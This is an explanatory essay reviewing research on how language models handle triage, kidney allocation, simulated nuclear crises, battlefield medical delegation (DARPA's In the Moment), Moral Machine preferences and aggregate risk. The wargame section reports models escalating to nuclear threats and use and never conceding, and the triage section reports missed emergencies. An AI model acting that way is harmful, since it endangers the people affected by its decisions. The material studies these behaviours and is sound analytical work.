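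The researchers attribute most of this difference to default trade-offs, because every model was good at telling which patients were sicker. Given a randomly chosen emergency and non-emergency, the models assigned the emergency a higher probability 95 to 99% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

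This is good evidence that a model can rank patients well and still give dangerous advice, but weaker evidence about what went wrong in ChatGPT Health. With GPT-5-mini's probability estimates, a suitable threshold would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same false-alarm rate, so the choice of threshold can't explain the whole gap. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the tool may not have followed one consistent ratio. GPT-5-mini's default also favoured safety when they asked it a plain yes-or-no question. Something in the product around the model, or in how Ramaswamy and colleagues put the question, must have contributed to the missed emergencies.

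The formula assumes two options, but ChatGPT Health had four, which could matter. In all 33 missed cases it chose the second most urgent, so the relevant harm was that of waiting a day or two for a doctor, which is smaller than the harm of getting no care at all. A system that underestimated how fast ketoacidosis can worsen would make the same choice as one that gave little weight to missed emergencies. The cost ratio can't distinguish the two, because it combines an estimate of the harm of delay with a judgement about how much that harm matters.

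The ratio also depends on the probabilities a model reports, and most of the models reported inaccurate ones. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability for patients of whom only 10% turn out to need emergency care. If it starts sending patients to hospital at 30%, its apparent ratio is about 2.3, but their true risk is 10%, which implies a ratio of 9. The researchers suggest that hospitals could avoid this problem by choosing the threshold that works best on a sample of their own reviewed cases.

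Which default is better also depends on how common emergencies are. A model with the least favourable combination of the other models' results would catch 94% of emergencies and have a false-alarm rate of 28%. In the 576 cases, it would catch about 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and send about 92 more people to hospital unnecessarily. It would be better for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral, which is surely most people.

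But one in nine of these cases was an emergency. If only one in a hundred were an emergency among real users, the same model would send about 39 extra people to hospital for each extra emergency it caught. With the most favourable combination, 100% and 12%, it would send only about four. If a tool used by millions of people were too cautious, it could fill emergency departments with healthy people. OpenAI would therefore have had some reason to keep false alarms down, though there is no public evidence that it chose this particular balance.

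Developers can state a ratio instead of accepting the default, but not every model follows it. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to it with reasoning turned off. Two Claude models shifted toward the stated ratio but not far enough, especially when it was extreme.

Differences between models can also reflect ability rather than values. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. If the models had differed only in how they weighed misses against false alarms, the one with the most misses should have had the fewest false alarms. Instead, false alarms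 rose in the same order, from 5.3% to 7.3%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but Grok was probably just worse at the task.

### Letters, sentences and conversations

The main published objection to the original test concerns its format. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D and to use only the information in the message. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same case descriptions to six other models in several formats. On the four descriptions behind the 52% figure, these models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in the words a patient would use and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter, it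 was 21%.

The free answers explain much of the jump. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, getting seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two language models graded the answers. They were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often classed this advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A patient without a meter who followed the advice would have gone straight to hospital, but the test would have counted the answer as a missed emergency.

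But models sometimes score better in free text than when they choose a letter. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues had prepared themselves, three models chose the emergency letter in 0 to 24% of runs but recommended emergency care every time in free text. An earlier version of their paper concluded that natural conversation restores performance. They withdrew that claim after the larger experiment, and now say their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it's scored.

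The physician who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study's standard, and thought the emergency department wasn't the only defensible answer for the asthma patient, who accounts for most of the 33 misses. This is one physician's opinion against the agreement of three, but part of the 52% figure may reflect a dispute among doctors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that its advice was safe, but they do show that the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often real users would get bad advice.

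OpenAI's reply implies that a conversation would have gone better than a single question. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. They tested six models on the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level hospital scale, using 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations and 50 that clinicians wrote. The models gave a level after the opening exchange, in which the patient says what is wrong, and again at four later points in the conversation.

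When given a complete written record, the models agreed moderately well with the correct levels, scoring 0.59 to 0.70 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They did much worse with the conversations, and seeing more of a conversation generally didn't help. Removing the opening exchange changed their answers at every later point, while removing later parts made almost no difference. In the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six.

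The researchers also let the models wait for more information before answering. On 50 of the simulated conversations, the best model scored 0.295. Three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943, and they tended to wait longer. The models could still pick out warning signs from the later parts of a conversation, but they didn't use them properly when choosing a level.

A cost ratio can't fix this kind of failure. Telling a model to treat missed emergencies as ten times worse will make it refer more people, but it won't make it take account of what the patient said in the tenth minute. The high accuracy of the rankings in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* came from case descriptions that gave all the facts at once, which may be why that study found so little wrong with how the models used evidence. But Srirag and colleagues' models read a nurse's questions instead of asking their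 own, so their results don't settle how well a chatbot would do if it led the conversation.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

There is a fact about whether a triage patient needs emergency care, but no such fact settles which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models this choice in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, using scenarios that earlier researchers had given to people. Neither the scenarios nor the instructions specified what should count in the decision.

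When the patients differed in only one respect, the models usually gave the kidney to the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less consistent about dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more family members to support, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

Larger differences appeared when several considerations conflicted. In one experiment, each patient was young or old, drank rarely or heavily, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they could still favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of everything else, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

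Philosophers call such a ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Few people would accept it for patients, because if drinking always comes first, no difference in age or health could outweigh a difference in drinking. The choices also don't show why drinking comes first. A model that favours light drinkers might be reproducing a prediction that they will live longer or a judgement that heavy drinkers deserve less help, and those reasons would call for different objections.

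People and models also differed in how they handled close calls. When given the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more than the other models, though much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" or a statement that both patients deserved the kidney made little difference to most models. Even without the coin, people went against the majority choice about 17% of the time, while the models went against their own most common choice only 0.2 to 6% of the time.

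That last comparison isn't quite fair, because it is between many different people and one model answering repeatedly. A single person who faced the same choice 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed model answers everyone who consults it, so it should be compared with the whole population. How strong this reply is depends on how many people rely on the same model.

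It is also unclear whether models should flip coins more often. New York's simulated ventilator lottery did badly because it treated patients with very different chances of survival as equal. A firm answer is a problem mainly when it hides how close the decision was, because a doctor who sees only "Patient A" has no reason to reconsider. Training on people's choices made some smaller models choose the coin more often, but over 60% of the time they did so in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

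The scenarios leave out medical compatibility and most other factors in real allocation, and the participants came mainly from Western, educated populations. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may rank patients differently. The study is stronger evidence that default priorities vary between models than that any particular current model favours light drinkers.

### Simulated nuclear crises

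A leader in a military crisis has to weigh losing territory, or looking weak, against the harm of escalating. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames in 2024 in which language models made these choices for invented countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

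Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw them described in words, without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

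Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side made nuclear threats or alerts in every game, and both did in 95% of them. The models used nuclear weapons less often than they threatened to, but still in most of their games:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
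| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading unless accidents are taken into account. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice, while Gemini chose it deliberately once. There were so few games that each of these percentages represents only one or two events.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it showed restraint most of the way through, then launched several nuclear strikes just before time ran out, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the strikes into full nuclear war. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the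 games without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it behaves.

The models never used any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when they were losing. The most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made it harder for models to learn to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Playing a game with winners and losers may also have affected their choices. People can launch missiles in a board game without being willing to do so in office, and Payne's games included no human players for comparison.

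Jensen and colleagues used a simpler design and collected many more answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models chose from a fixed list of options. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

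These rates look much lower than Payne's, but the two studies count different things. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once. His games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had an independent 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would do so in about a quarter of 16-turn games, which is still well below Payne's figures. Opponents who escalate in response, and scenarios that give one side a risk-tolerant leader, could account for some of the remaining gap.

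The answers also depended on details that nobody had presented as reasons. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was making the decision, although the scenario was otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues note that this might be sound strategy, since countries differ, and that they can't determine this from their design. They also cite another study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, a difference that is harder to defend.

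When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, shuffling the options each time, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the prompts. The models in the kidney study, by contrast, almost always repeated their answers. A language model may therefore apply a rigid priority to one kind of decision and have no stable priority in another, and a single answer doesn't show which is the case.

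Neither experiment shows how a government would use these models. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format is "not meant to reproduce" real use, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting the options a leader sees. To measure that influence, researchers would have to give human decision-makers advice from different models and compare their decisions.

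## Can a machine be built to decide as a chosen person or public would?

A language model given no instructions for ranking patients ranks them by priorities that nobody chose. A developer could instead pick a person whose judgement others already rely on and build a machine to decide as that person would. DARPA's In the Moment programme attempts this for battlefield triage.

DARPA's In the Moment programme tests whether people are more willing to hand over decisions to a machine that shares their priorities. The agency's summary, *In the Moment*, contrasts this with research on low-stakes uses such as chat, where the main aim is to stop a model from behaving offensively. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. Because there is no set of correct answers to test a machine against, the programme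 studies human characteristics, such as risk tolerance and rule-following, that a machine could share with the person relying on it.

DARPA's podcast episode *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the programme's goal as building algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently, not only to advise. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, a software company that built one of the systems, a second phase began in April 2025 and covers "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which no person supervises the machine's choices.

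### Four tendencies

The programme describes people by their decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how they decide. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four:

- Merit focus is how far someone prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation, for example by treating a driver who caused a crash after the passengers.
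- Affiliation focus is how far someone prioritises patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage exposes them to danger.
- Search or stay is how far someone prioritises looking for more casualties over treating the ones they have already found.

None of these definitions implies that a high score is good or bad. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier, less neutral set of attributes. It included fairness, and gave favouring members of one's own group as an example of lacking it. The name "affiliation focus" covers much the same behaviour without criticising it. A neutral name makes sense while researchers are only measuring how medics behave, but the same score is later used to tell a machine how to decide.

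A medic who stays behind cover is protecting her own life, so it is odd to copy her caution into software, which has no life to protect. If a machine with her setting directs other medics, it will decide how much danger they should face. Goodall had a similar worry about cars that learn self-preservation from their drivers.

### From a medic's answers to a machine's choice

The process starts with test scenarios that force a medic to choose between priorities. Hu and colleagues published a set of 62, written by cognitive scientists, in which each answer stands for a high or low level of one of six attributes. The set covers these attributes unevenly, with 21 scenarios about utilitarianism, which here means trying to save the most people, and only three about sticking to protocol.

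The researcher who wrote each scenario decided which level each answer stood for, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. They meant the labels to be obvious, but a label can't show why a particular medic chose an answer. For example, she might treat a comrade first because she knows his medical history, but the test would record a preference for her own unit.

The simplest way to align a language model with an attribute is to describe the attribute in the model's instructions and tell it to decide accordingly. Hu and colleagues also asked the model five times to show a high level of the attribute and five times to show a low level. An answer gained a vote each time the model chose it under the desired setting and lost one each time the model chose it under the opposite setting. With Llama 2 13B, an openly available model from 2023, the share of answers that matched a low target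 rose from 50.6% without instructions to 76.1% with them, and to 86.4% with the voting. Falcon 7B hardly responded to the instructions, so how well the method works depends on the model.

A later method takes the final choice away from the language model. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, give the model a definition of one attribute, five scored examples and all the available options. The model explains its reasoning and then scores how strongly each option expresses that attribute, from 0 to 1. After repeating this for every attribute, a short calculation compares the scores with the target, which is the set of attribute levels the machine is supposed to match. If $s_k$ is an option's score on attribute $k$ and $t_k$ is the target, the option's distance from the target is

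$$d=\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k-t_k)^2}.$$

The machine picks the option with the smallest distance.

In this example with invented scores, a vehicle has overturned and injured two soldiers about equally badly. Reed is from the medic's unit and caused the crash by speeding. Osman is from another unit and was a passenger. One medic scored 0.7 for affiliation and 0.4 for merit on a test, while a second medic scored 0.3 for affiliation and 0.7 for merit.

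| Option | Affiliation score | Merit score | Distance from first medic | Distance from second medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Reed first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Treat Osman first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

A machine matched to the first medic treats Reed first, and one matched to the second treats Osman first. The language model needs to score the options only once, because switching medics changes only the target. Anyone with access to the numbers can also see why the machine made its choice, which is much harder when a language model outputs only a decision.

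The machine can also make mistakes that a medic wouldn't. If Osman were bleeding heavily, the first medic would probably treat him at once, but the machine would still pick Reed unless the bleeding changed the scores or medical need was one of the attributes.

The machine can also be more rigid than the person it copies. Suppose a third medic scores 0.6 for affiliation because she put her own unit first in 60% of the test scenarios. If affiliation is the only attribute, and putting her unit first scores 0.9 while the other option scores 0.2, the machine will put her unit first every time, because 0.6 is closer to 0.9.

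Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions and on people's ratings of chatbot answers, not on triage. It picked the option closest to the target 55 to 68% of the time, depending on the data and the model, compared with about half the time for random choice. It did better than simply instructing the model, which tended towards high-scoring answers even when the target was low. But it missed too often for anyone to assume that a machine will act on the target it is given.

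Kitware (2025) reports that, in triage, the method raised the average alignment score by 31% over a model without a target. That score is 1 minus the gap between the machine's average attribute level and the target, so a machine can score well while disagreeing with the person in many individual scenarios. For example, if a medic favours her own unit in five scenarios out of ten, a machine that favours the unit only in the other five would get a perfect score while disagreeing with her in all ten.

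### The thief and the bystander

A single setting can change which patient a language model chooses to treat first. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a scenario from Hu and colleagues' dataset, in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief is more seriously injured. With no target set, the model Mistral 7B chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set it to a high level of moral desert, the tendency to favour patients who have behaved better, it chose the other person first and gave that person's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

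The injuries and the model's medical knowledge were the same both times. Only the value a user had selected from a menu was different. This demonstration used one scenario, and models don't always follow their settings so closely. Across the six attributes, four models that received such instructions gave the labelled answer 66 to 75% of the time on average. Without instructions they scored about 50%, but that figure doesn't measure their values, because the test calls for the high answer once and the low answer once, and a model that answers the same way both times gets one of them right.

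### Whether medics would delegate

McVay and colleagues tested the programme's central idea on military medical staff. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Each participant answered the test scenarios, reviewed the choices of several AI decision-makers, and rated how much they trusted each one. Some of the decision-makers closely matched the participant's own attributes, some matched them poorly, and a baseline system had no target attributes to match.

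The slides that report these results are undated, but they most likely come from the August 2026 meeting of MHSRS, the US military's medical research symposium. The MHSRS website that hosts them now offers the talks from that meeting, which the Military Health System (2026) scheduled for 3 to 6 August. The slides also cover matching on several attributes at once, a goal of the phase that began in April 2025. They could instead come from the 2025 meeting.

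Participants trusted a system more when its choices were closer to their own. The correlation was .22 when the system matched one attribute and .23 when it matched several. Both correlations are statistically clear but weak, since alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. But when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

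These findings are compatible because a slight preference is enough to settle a choice between two options, even if it barely changes a rating, and some people rate everything higher than others do. The 85% also matches the second phase's target, which Kitware describes as an increase from 60%. But participants had to choose one of the systems and could not reject both, so the 85% is not the share of medics who would let a machine run triage.

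The programme's own evaluation team produced the results, and two of the researchers work at Kitware. McVay and colleagues also report that the test scenarios predicted how participants behaved in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties, though the slides give no effect sizes. That result matters because someone who answers calmly at a desk may act differently under fire. The study did not measure whether casualties would have done better under the aligned system.

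A British trial used a similar design in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news release from the UK's defence research laboratory, says that medics reviewed the decisions of a simulated lead medic and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. The researchers told the participants only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI. This keeps people's general feelings about machines out of the comparison, but it also means the trial can't show whether they would delegate to something they knew was a machine. The release, published in March 2026, gives no results.

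### Agreement and being right

People tend to trust those who agree with them, whether or not the shared view is right. A medic who favours her own unit will probably trust a machine that does the same more than one that doesn't. Her trust is evidence that the machine resembles her, but it gives a soldier from another unit no reason to accept his place in the queue for treatment. A more accurate copy would be worse for him, since it would reproduce her partiality more closely.

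The programme's researchers would reply that competent experts differ and that no single answer is correct. McVay and colleagues present alignment as something to add to a system that is already competent. *From Talk to Triage* argues more broadly that developers should identify the values that matter in a particular setting and to particular users, rather than look for one universal set.

This reply has some merit. Even without a target, a language model favours some patients over others by default. Setting a target at least makes the priorities explicit, so a commander who sees an affiliation setting of 0.7 can object to it.

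But the reply works better for some attributes than for others. A medic who stays with a patient and one who goes to look for more casualties are both trying to help the wounded, and they may disagree only about which approach will help most. If neither is clearly better, it seems reasonable for the machine to follow the medic using it. Affiliation focus is different because it gives weight to a patient's relationship with the medic, which has nothing to do with the patient's need. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. In Dstl's example of affiliation, the patients have comparable injuries, so unit loyalty would only break a tie. That strengthens the case for tolerating it, but a lottery could also break the tie.

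Experience also supports some kinds of judgement better than others. Years of treating wounds give a medic good reasons for her view of who will die without a tourniquet, but much less authority on whether thieves deserve to wait. Copying all of an expert's judgement transfers both kinds, and the attributes are designed to pick out the kind in which her expertise counts least.

*From Talk to Triage* argues for choosing values to suit the setting, but somebody still has to decide which values to allow. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) acknowledges this problem for any model that users can steer. Developers may want to rule out some attributes, and their choice can be subjective or arbitrary. For example, the programme could measure affiliation focus in medics and then set it to zero in every machine. Medics who favour their own unit might then trust the machines less, so fair treatment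 could conflict with the programme's measure of success.

The choice of whom to ask also matters. Everyone who rated the systems in McVay and colleagues' study might do the triage themselves. Casualties have at least as much at stake, and they might object to priorities that medics find natural. The medic whose decisions are copied won't be present when the system chooses, which bears on the separate question of whether she is responsible for what it does.

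### Copying a public

Designers who don't want to rely on one person's values could copy a whole population's. The best-known attempt to collect such values is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors an automated car with failed brakes and asked whom it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, so the machine's decisions would depend on which public the designer copied.

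Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) turned answers from 1.3 million of those visitors into a decision procedure in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to features of an outcome, such as the number of children who survive. The system can then predict how that person would vote on a new dilemma. If $x$ lists the features of an outcome and $\beta_i$ lists person $i$'s weights, that person's predicted value for the outcome is $\beta_i\cdot x$, with random variation to allow for inconsistent answers. The researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single list, $\bar\beta$. The system can decide a new dilemma without another vote by choosing the outcome with the highest $\bar\beta\cdot x$.

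Averaging people's weights can produce a decision that the majority would reject. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 slightly prefer saving a younger person over an older one, with a weight of 0.2 each, and the other 40 firmly prefer saving the older person, with a weight of −0.5 each. The average is −0.08, so the system saves the older person. In this kind of model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights, so a minority can outweigh a majority whose answers vary more. Some people will welcome that as a way of counting strength of feeling, but people could also answer consistently because they are following a crude rule.

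The scenarios are a poor guide to real emergencies. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew who would die under each option, and often knew the victims' occupations. A rescue coordinator has only probabilities and seldom knows whether a casualty is a doctor or a criminal. This objection applies mainly to the data, since the voting method could work with more realistic questions. But better scenarios wouldn't fix the sample, which consisted of volunteers who found the website and included disproportionately many young men.

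Prejudice is a harder problem, because a perfect survey would record it accurately. Awad and colleagues found that visitors tended to spare people of higher social status over homeless people, and spared criminals less often than dogs. A designer could hide social status from the system, but she would then be overruling the public because she thinks its preference is wrong. She could no longer defend the system's other choices merely by saying that the public made them. In 2017 a German government ethics commission rejected the widespread preference for saving the young, saying that automated cars must not choose between victims by age or sex.

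The survey may also have produced some of the preferences it recorded. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a characteristic shouldn't count. When they offered people the option of treating both sides equally, most chose it for characteristics such as sex and social status. Someone forced to choose between an executive and a homeless person may pick the executive even if they don't think a car should be programmed to do so.

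Voting still has an advantage over copying one medic because the people the system might harm can take part. This could justify using a fair vote to settle questions that have several acceptable answers. It's a weaker justification for letting a majority decide that some group's lives count for less.

### Answers that change

Copying the decisions of a person or a public assumes that people's answers reveal something reasonably stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*. In ten sessions over about two weeks, they asked participants the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10 to 18% of the time. They were less consistent on the cases they found harder and took longer to answer.

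*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a follow-up by Keswani and colleagues, found a similar range of 6 to 20% among more than 400 people. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices, and for several participants the model changed considerably between sessions. Models trained on a person's earlier answers became worse at predicting the later ones.

Copying can still be useful despite these rates, because people gave the same answer at least four times out of five, and an attribute score that averages many scenarios should be steadier than any single answer. But the rates limit what a match can mean. If a medic agrees with her own earlier answers only 85% of the time, a machine that agrees with them 95% of the time is copying one day's answers more closely than she would herself. People also waver most in the hardest cases, which are the ones In the Moment is meant to handle.

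Kidney allocation on a screen is calmer than battlefield triage, so medics' priorities may be more or less stable than these figures suggest. A programme could test the same medics again after some months and update their targets, but it would have to decide which changes to accept. If a medic becomes much more protective of her own unit after her first mass-casualty incident, she may have learned something about what a unit needs to keep working, or she may be grieving, and her answers to the scenarios would be the same in both cases.

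## Is the right choice in one case still right when it is repeated many times?

Medics answering a triage questionnaire and visitors to the Moral Machine consider one emergency at a time, but software that copies their answers may apply them in thousands. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that repetition can change which choice is right, even if every emergency is identical.

Her argument starts from what she calls the moral proxy problem. The problem is whether a machine acts on behalf of the person who would otherwise have faced the single choice, such as a rescue coordinator, or on behalf of the designer or regulator who sets the choices of many machines at once.

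A coordinator decides what to do about the accident in front of her, while a designer has reason to take the aggregate perspective and judge a choice by the combined results of all the cases in which it will be repeated. The two perspectives often lead to the same choice. If automated cars cause fewer traffic jams when they all drive in the same style, each owner has a reason to accept a common rule. Thoma therefore uses an example in which the cases don't affect one another, so coordination brings no benefit.

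### The rescue centre

An automated rescue centre has one team and must choose between two accidents. At Accident 1, the team is certain to save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 1 at Accident 1 and 1.5 at Accident 2, so a risk-neutral system sends the team to Accident 2.

A cautious coordinator might still choose Accident 1 to be sure of saving somebody. For readers who find that choice unreasonable, Thoma lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. The gamble then saves 1.02 people on average, so a risk-neutral coordinator would still have to take it, but few people would blame a coordinator who chose the certain rescue.

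Now suppose a designer has to choose one rule for $n$ cases like the original one, and the result of each case tells us nothing about the others. Always taking the certain rescue saves $n$ people. Always gambling saves three people per success, so it does worse only if fewer than a third of the gambles succeed. The chance of that is

$$P(\text{gambling saves fewer})=\sum_{k<n/3}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^n.$$

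With one case, the chance that gambling does worse is 50%. With ten cases, gambling does worse if three or fewer succeed, because three successes save only nine people. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of success and failure, 176 have three or fewer successes, so the chance is about 17%. With a hundred cases, gambling does worse if 33 or fewer succeed, and the chance of that is about 0.04%.

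The coordinator's caution made sense because the alternative carried an even chance of saving nobody. A designer who applies the same caution to a hundred cases gives up 50 lives on average to avoid a 0.04% chance of saving fewer people. That is why Thoma calls the "safe" rule unreasonably risk-averse.

The same thing can happen with smaller risks that come up more often. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Many drivers might stay in lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills about 300 people on average, and changing lanes kills about 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

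The number of cases needed depends on how good the gamble is. With the 34% version of the rescue, always gambling still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people over a hundred cases than never gambling would. That chance falls below half a percent only after more than 30,000 cases. A designer whose software will handle a few hundred rescues could therefore reasonably refuse the 34% gamble. The argument rules out strong caution over many cases, but it doesn't show that every designer must follow expected value exactly.

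### When one fault decides every case

The calculation depends heavily on Thoma's stated assumption that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that reaching the three people at Accident 2 always requires the same new radio, and a hidden fault has a 50% chance of stopping it from working underground. Each rescue still has a 50% chance of success, but now the rescues all succeed or all fail, so a hundred gambles save either 300 people or nobody. The average is still 150, and the chance of saving nobody stays at 50% however many cases there are.

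A smaller shared risk also matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault that makes every gamble fail. If there is no fault, each gamble succeeds independently about 56% of the time, which keeps the overall chance at 50%. The chance that always gambling saves fewer people than always taking the certain rescue is then as follows:

| Number of cases | Independent cases | 10% chance of a shared fault | One fault decides every case |
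|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 19% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 10% | 50% |

In the middle column, the chance never falls below 10%. Repetition averages out bad luck in individual rescues but not a mistake that all the rescues share. The influenza timetable in New York's ventilator rule would have been such a mistake for COVID-19 patients.

If the cases arrive one at a time, a designer may do better than either rule by gambling on the first, then continuing to gamble if the radio works and taking the certain rescue if it doesn't. When the same fault would make every gamble fail, this saves 300 people half the time and 99 the other half, or about 200 on average. Thoma's example excludes this strategy by requiring the same choice in every case. The strategy also wouldn't help in an earthquake, where all the calls come at once, or if nobody told the designer how the first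 rescue went.

### Copying the coordinator or counting the total

Thoma concludes that designers face a dilemma. Machines that copy people's considered judgements about single cases will almost certainly produce worse results across many cases, but machines designed for the best overall results will make some choices that a person in the same situation could not permissibly make. She sees no obvious answer, and suggests it may depend on the context.

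One argument for copying the coordinator is that reasonable people disagree about risk. Thoma suggests that governments and technology companies might respect this disagreement by leaving the choice to individuals, for example by letting each user adjust how cautious the machine is. This seems right when users mainly risk their own money or safety. The argument is weaker for a rescue service, because the coordinator would be adjusting the risk to other people's lives.

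Designers, however, do determine the results of many choices, and to copy the coordinator's caution they would have to ignore what they know about the total. But under a policy of gambling, about half of the rescue teams would come back having saved nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, and they would have to live with a choice they might never have made themselves.

The nearest thing to a published reply is probably *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), though it draws on a later paper by Thoma. It distinguishes an AI system that represents its user, and so should share the user's attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude to risk is set by developers to get good results. There are also options in between, such as letting users choose their level of caution within limits, or having developers make the system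 more cautious when more is at stake.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also ask whether people value caution for its own sake or as a means to something else. If the coordinator is cautious only because she wants to save people, copying her caution a hundred times would defeat her purpose. If she is cautious because she hates gambling, that is a poor reason to let more people die, even though it is a good reason to let her avoid gambles with her own savings.

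Many of the examples come from finance, where someone who always invests safely will probably retire with less. The comparison with rescue is imperfect because an investor's gains make up for her own losses, whereas saving three people at one accident can't compensate the person the team left at the other.

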